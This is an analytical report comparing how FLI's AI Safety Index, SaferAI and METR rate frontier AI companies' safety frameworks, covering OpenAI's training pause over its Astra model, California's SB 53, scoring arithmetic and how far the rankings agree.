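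The rule first applied to a real case after FLI had finished collecting evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published later that month, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and stopped many research tasks until it could move them to more secure systems. It cited the evidence about Astra and a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as its reasons. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release.

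This is the best evidence against the charge of weak enforcement. OpenAI applied a threshold written in words to its own model, acted before it was certain, and accepted what it called great cost and delays. However, some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security, and OpenAI decided what the Critical standard should require. A company that can write the standard after reaching the threshold can also decide how long the halt lasts. OpenAI's August account does not mention the halt rule, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI paused because of the framework or would have paused anyway. OpenAI now plans to revise the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment.

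### What the law adds

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported. The law requires large developers to publish a framework. A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, notes that the law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers.

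Companies have considerable control over which promises the law covers. OpenAI and Anthropic make their clearest promises in documents they did not write for the regulator. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's SB 53, but its halt rule is in the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases, so a court might consider both. Anthropic similarly uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

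The legal documents also leave companies discretion. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, but it decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A regulator could much more easily punish a company for skipping a promised test than for judging the result too generously.

A company can also change its promises. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. It announces each change by the date the change takes effect, and OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its legal framework, with reasons, within 30 days. These disclosures let the public see when a company weakens its promises, but they don't stop the company from doing so.

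An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, according to another California State Assembly analysis, but legislators dropped the requirement before passing the law. GovAI notes that New York's RAISE Act also builds on the companies' frameworks. FLI also gave its reviewers Illinois's SB 315 for comparison.

In Europe, companies can use the EU Code of Practice to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. To do this, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. It also promises to draw up a plan to correct any departure it finds from the code. A regulator can therefore examine OpenAI's reasoning as well as its list of procedures, though OpenAI still does the first assessment itself.

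Anthropic thinks its recommendations for the industry would work best if outside bodies decided which developers had to argue that their systems were safe and whether those arguments were good enough, but SB 53 doesn't assign either decision to anyone.

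## Do SaferAI and METR reach the same verdict?

SaferAI scores the companies' safety frameworks in percentages and reaches a verdict close to the Index's. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead but rate even their frameworks as weak. They disagree mainly over Google DeepMind, which SaferAI places much further behind OpenAI than the Index does. METR compares what the frameworks contain but does not judge how good they are.

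### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI asks AI companies to meet standards from aviation, nuclear power and finance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) turns those standards into 65 criteria under four headings, each worth a quarter of the total. The Index borrowed these headings as its indicators.

Each criterion can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework does not mention the practice, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if nothing could be improved. A company also scores higher for writing "we will" than for writing "we may".

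OpenAI's risk tolerance shows how the scores combine. In June 2025 SaferAI had three equally weighted criteria for defining a tolerance. OpenAI scored 50% for describing one in words, 10% for putting it partly in numbers, and 0% for stating both a severity and a probability. The average is 20%. This average makes up 80% of the score for setting a tolerance. The other 20% depends on how the company chose it, for instance whether it consulted regulators, and there OpenAI scored zero:

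0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16%

Setting a tolerance counts for 35% of risk analysis and evaluation. The remaining 65% is for turning the tolerance into measurable indicators, where OpenAI scored 44%:

0.35 × 16 + 0.65 × 44 = 34%

OpenAI scored 27%, 36% and 38% under the other three headings, so its overall score was also 34%. With these weights, perfect marks on all three criteria for defining a tolerance would have added less than six points to the overall score.

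At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the headings, another scored governance, and two more then checked everything. SaferAI publishes a quotation and a reason for each score, so a company can see why it lost points.

SaferAI's main caveat is that it scores whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company can score well for defining a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues also call their standard aspirational and think low scores may be natural in such a young field, so a score of 34% is not comparable to 34% in an exam.

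### The scores so far

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, on a scale of 0 to 5. According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, every company fell far short of a score above 4, which SaferAI would call strong. Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that xAI did worst. Those ratings covered everything the companies had published, including research papers and system cards, which describe individual models. SaferAI has since scored only the frameworks, because companies differ greatly in how much else they publish.

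In July 2025 Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that even Anthropic was far from having strong practices. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done better in the first round. The narrower scope may partly explain their fall, since Google DeepMind in particular no longer got credit for its safety research.

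The study by Stelling and colleagues, first posted in December 2025, extended the ratings to all twelve companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit:

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
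| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
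| Peer ceiling | 51% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% |

SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. The study discloses this.

The companies score low for much the same reasons that the panel criticized them. No company states a risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, and none sets a clear numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks. Eight of the twelve score zero for looking for risks that nobody has listed yet. Safeguards against losing control of a model score even lower than other safeguards, with a median of 6%. Only Anthropic has a dedicated executive risk officer. None of the twelve promises to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

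The peer ceiling is the score an imaginary company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. At 51%, it is almost three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use. Companies outside the leading AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) hold the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria. Amazon, for example, devotes nearly three pages to its information security, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. But as Stelling and colleagues point out, a company without the most dangerous models can make ambitious promises more easily, because it may never have to keep them.

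The ceiling of 28% for risk analysis and evaluation must be too low by the study's own definition. It equals OpenAI's score, which is possible only if no other company beat OpenAI on any criterion. But G42 scored 90% for describing the security that a model needs at each level of danger, and OpenAI scored 10%. If SaferAI has kept its June 2025 weights, that one criterion would raise the ceiling by almost three points. The overall ceiling should therefore be somewhat above 51%. The error also weakens the study's suggestion that companies do badly on risk analysis because good methods may not exist yet, since that suggestion rests partly on the low ceiling.

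The Future of Life Institute mentions a further SaferAI update in July 2026 but does not give the scores.

### Promises that became weaker

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them. Stelling and colleagues found that both companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification.

Google DeepMind's framework used to define one threshold for AI research as a substantial acceleration over the 2020–2024 rate of progress, such as a doubling. Version 3.0, from September 2025, refers only to "historical rates". It also replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind had promised to update a model's safety case (the argument that the model is safe enough), but now says it may do so if it thinks this necessary. A new clause lets the company consider marginal risk when deciding on a release.

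xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The final version, from August, says only that xAI may give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. The draft also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and the final version says that xAI "may" do so.

When a company weakens its public wording without giving reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether its internal practice has also weakened, or whether the old promise was badly designed. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic, which explained at length why it removed its promise to pause unilaterally from version 3.0. That explanation makes the change easier to judge, though the new commitment is still weaker.

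### What METR records

METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the same twelve frameworks as SaferAI's study. For each of nine elements, it lists the companies whose frameworks include that element and quotes the relevant passages alongside the matching parts of the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53.

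| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards for models in use | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
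| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | none |

METR's table looks far more favourable than SaferAI's scores. METR finds that all twelve companies have something on accountability, but their median governance score from SaferAI is 20%. METR also counts xAI among the companies that protect their model weights, while SaferAI gives xAI 0% for its security measures because the company says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". Both read the text correctly, but METR checks whether a company addresses security at all, while SaferAI grades what exactly the company says it will do.

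METR and SaferAI differ in the same way on pausing. METR finds that eight companies set conditions for halting development. SaferAI scores no company above 50% on this policy, because the promises are incomplete or hedged. Meta, for example, promises to stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Meta could argue that this condition did not apply if a rival's model could do the same harm.

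METR does not total the elements in each framework, but the count is easy to make. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements and are also SaferAI's top six, although Amazon, with eight elements, ties with Microsoft on SaferAI's scale. Cohere comes last on both measures. The tally therefore separates fuller frameworks from thinner ones about as well as SaferAI's 65 criteria do. It cannot separate the leaders, since Anthropic and Microsoft both have all nine elements, while SaferAI gives Anthropic almost twice Microsoft's score.

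METR's comparison covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its entries on halting predate the change in version 3.0.

### The rankings side by side

SaferAI and the Index have five companies with frameworks in common. Their scales aren't comparable, so it makes more sense to compare how they rank the companies. The table pairs SaferAI's ratings with the Index's mean safety framework scores from about the same time.

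| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | Index, Summer 2025 | SaferAI, December 2025 | Index, Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 2.15 | 34% | 2.65 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.00 | 33% | 2.55 |
| Meta | 22% | 1.50 | 21% | 1.62 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 1.50 | 20% | 2.45 |
| xAI | 18% | 1.50 | 16% | 1.50 |

Five companies make ten pairs, and in July 2025 SaferAI and the Index ordered seven of them the same way. The other three were ties in the Index, which gave Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI the same score. In December, SaferAI and the Index agreed on nine pairs and disagreed only on the order of Google DeepMind and Meta. Only five of the 120 possible orders of five companies differ from SaferAI's by at most one pair, so a random order would agree this closely about 4% of the time.

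The one reversed pair doesn't matter much, because SaferAI has Meta ahead by a single point. The gap between Google DeepMind and OpenAI matters more, because SaferAI puts them 13 points apart, while the Winter 2025 panel put them only 0.10 apart.

Stelling and colleagues noticed that the Index rates Google DeepMind above Meta. They attribute the difference from their own results to their focus on explicit commitments, whereas other assessments also consider research and model cards. That may explain the overall grades, but the Index also rates Google DeepMind above Meta in its separate grade for frameworks.

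A likelier reason is that the panel can judge quality, and it objected that Meta had set the trigger for safeguards too high. Under SaferAI's method, a company earns credit for having a threshold and can lose little for setting it badly. The panel also approved of Google DeepMind adding new risks to its framework, while SaferAI marked the company down for hedged wording. Google DeepMind's reputation for safety research may also have influenced the panel.

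### Changes over time

The same revision of Google DeepMind's framework raised its Index score by 0.95 points but left its SaferAI score at 20%. Between June and December 2025, SaferAI raised Google DeepMind's scores by five points for risk identification and four for risk treatment, but lowered them by five for governance and ten for risk analysis and evaluation. Some of the ten-point drop probably came from stricter scoring, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also lost between five and nine points in that category without changing their frameworks.

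SaferAI's overall scores for unchanged documents are fairly steady. From June to December 2025, Anthropic's score went from 36% to 34% and OpenAI's from 34% to 33%. In the Index, both companies gained about half a point for the same documents over roughly the same period. This supports the view that the rise in the Index came from changes in grading, not in the frameworks.

SaferAI's scores are not perfectly stable either. Meta's overall score fell from 26% to 21% without a new framework. Meta's score for its policy on halting development dropped from 90% to 50%, while OpenAI's rose from 25% to 50%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could score the same passage differently. A lead of one or two points, such as Anthropic's over OpenAI, is therefore weak evidence of a better framework.

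The Index raised Anthropic to a B- after version 3.0 of its policy, even though the panel criticised the weaker pause commitment. The December 2025 study does not score that version. SaferAI's weights suggest that it would not have punished the change heavily. In June 2025, the criterion on halting development counted for

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 3.25%

of the total, and Anthropic had half marks on it. Losing all of them would have cost 1.6 points, which small improvements elsewhere could make up. A reviewer on the Index's panel is free to treat the pause commitment as the most important part of a framework. SaferAI's fixed weights do not allow that, so a company can give up its best-known promise and barely move in the ratings.

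### How independent is the agreement?

The panel's Summer 2025 grades were not independent of SaferAI's. The Future of Life Institute gave the panel SaferAI's scores as of 24 June, including the score and weight of each criterion, and access to the quotations behind them. Reviewers who put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top had just seen SaferAI do the same. But the panel did not simply copy the scores. It gave Meta and xAI the same score, while SaferAI had Meta seven points higher.

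For Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute replaced SaferAI's scores with descriptions of the frameworks. This makes the agreement in December better evidence, and it may help explain why the panel's assessment of Google DeepMind moved away from SaferAI's. But six of the eight reviewers had been on the Summer panel and could have remembered the scores.

In Summer 2026, FLI again used SaferAI's evidence in the panel's sheets. If SaferAI overlooked an important passage in a framework, the panel could easily have missed it too. Robert Trager, who joined the panel for that edition, has co-written a paper with SaferAI staff. This is a minor tie, since he was one of seven reviewers and had no part in the earlier grades.

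The first round is the most independent comparison, because the Index did not yet use SaferAI's indicators. In late 2024, SaferAI and the Index both ranked xAI last, although the Index had it tied with Meta and Zhipu. SaferAI ranked Google DeepMind second, while the Index put OpenAI second by 0.10 points.

SaferAI, METR and the Index all rely mainly on what companies publish, so even full agreement among them would not show that companies keep their promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to share its test results. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for cyberattack capabilities in xAI's draft framework. A month later, xAI published the final version without those thresholds.
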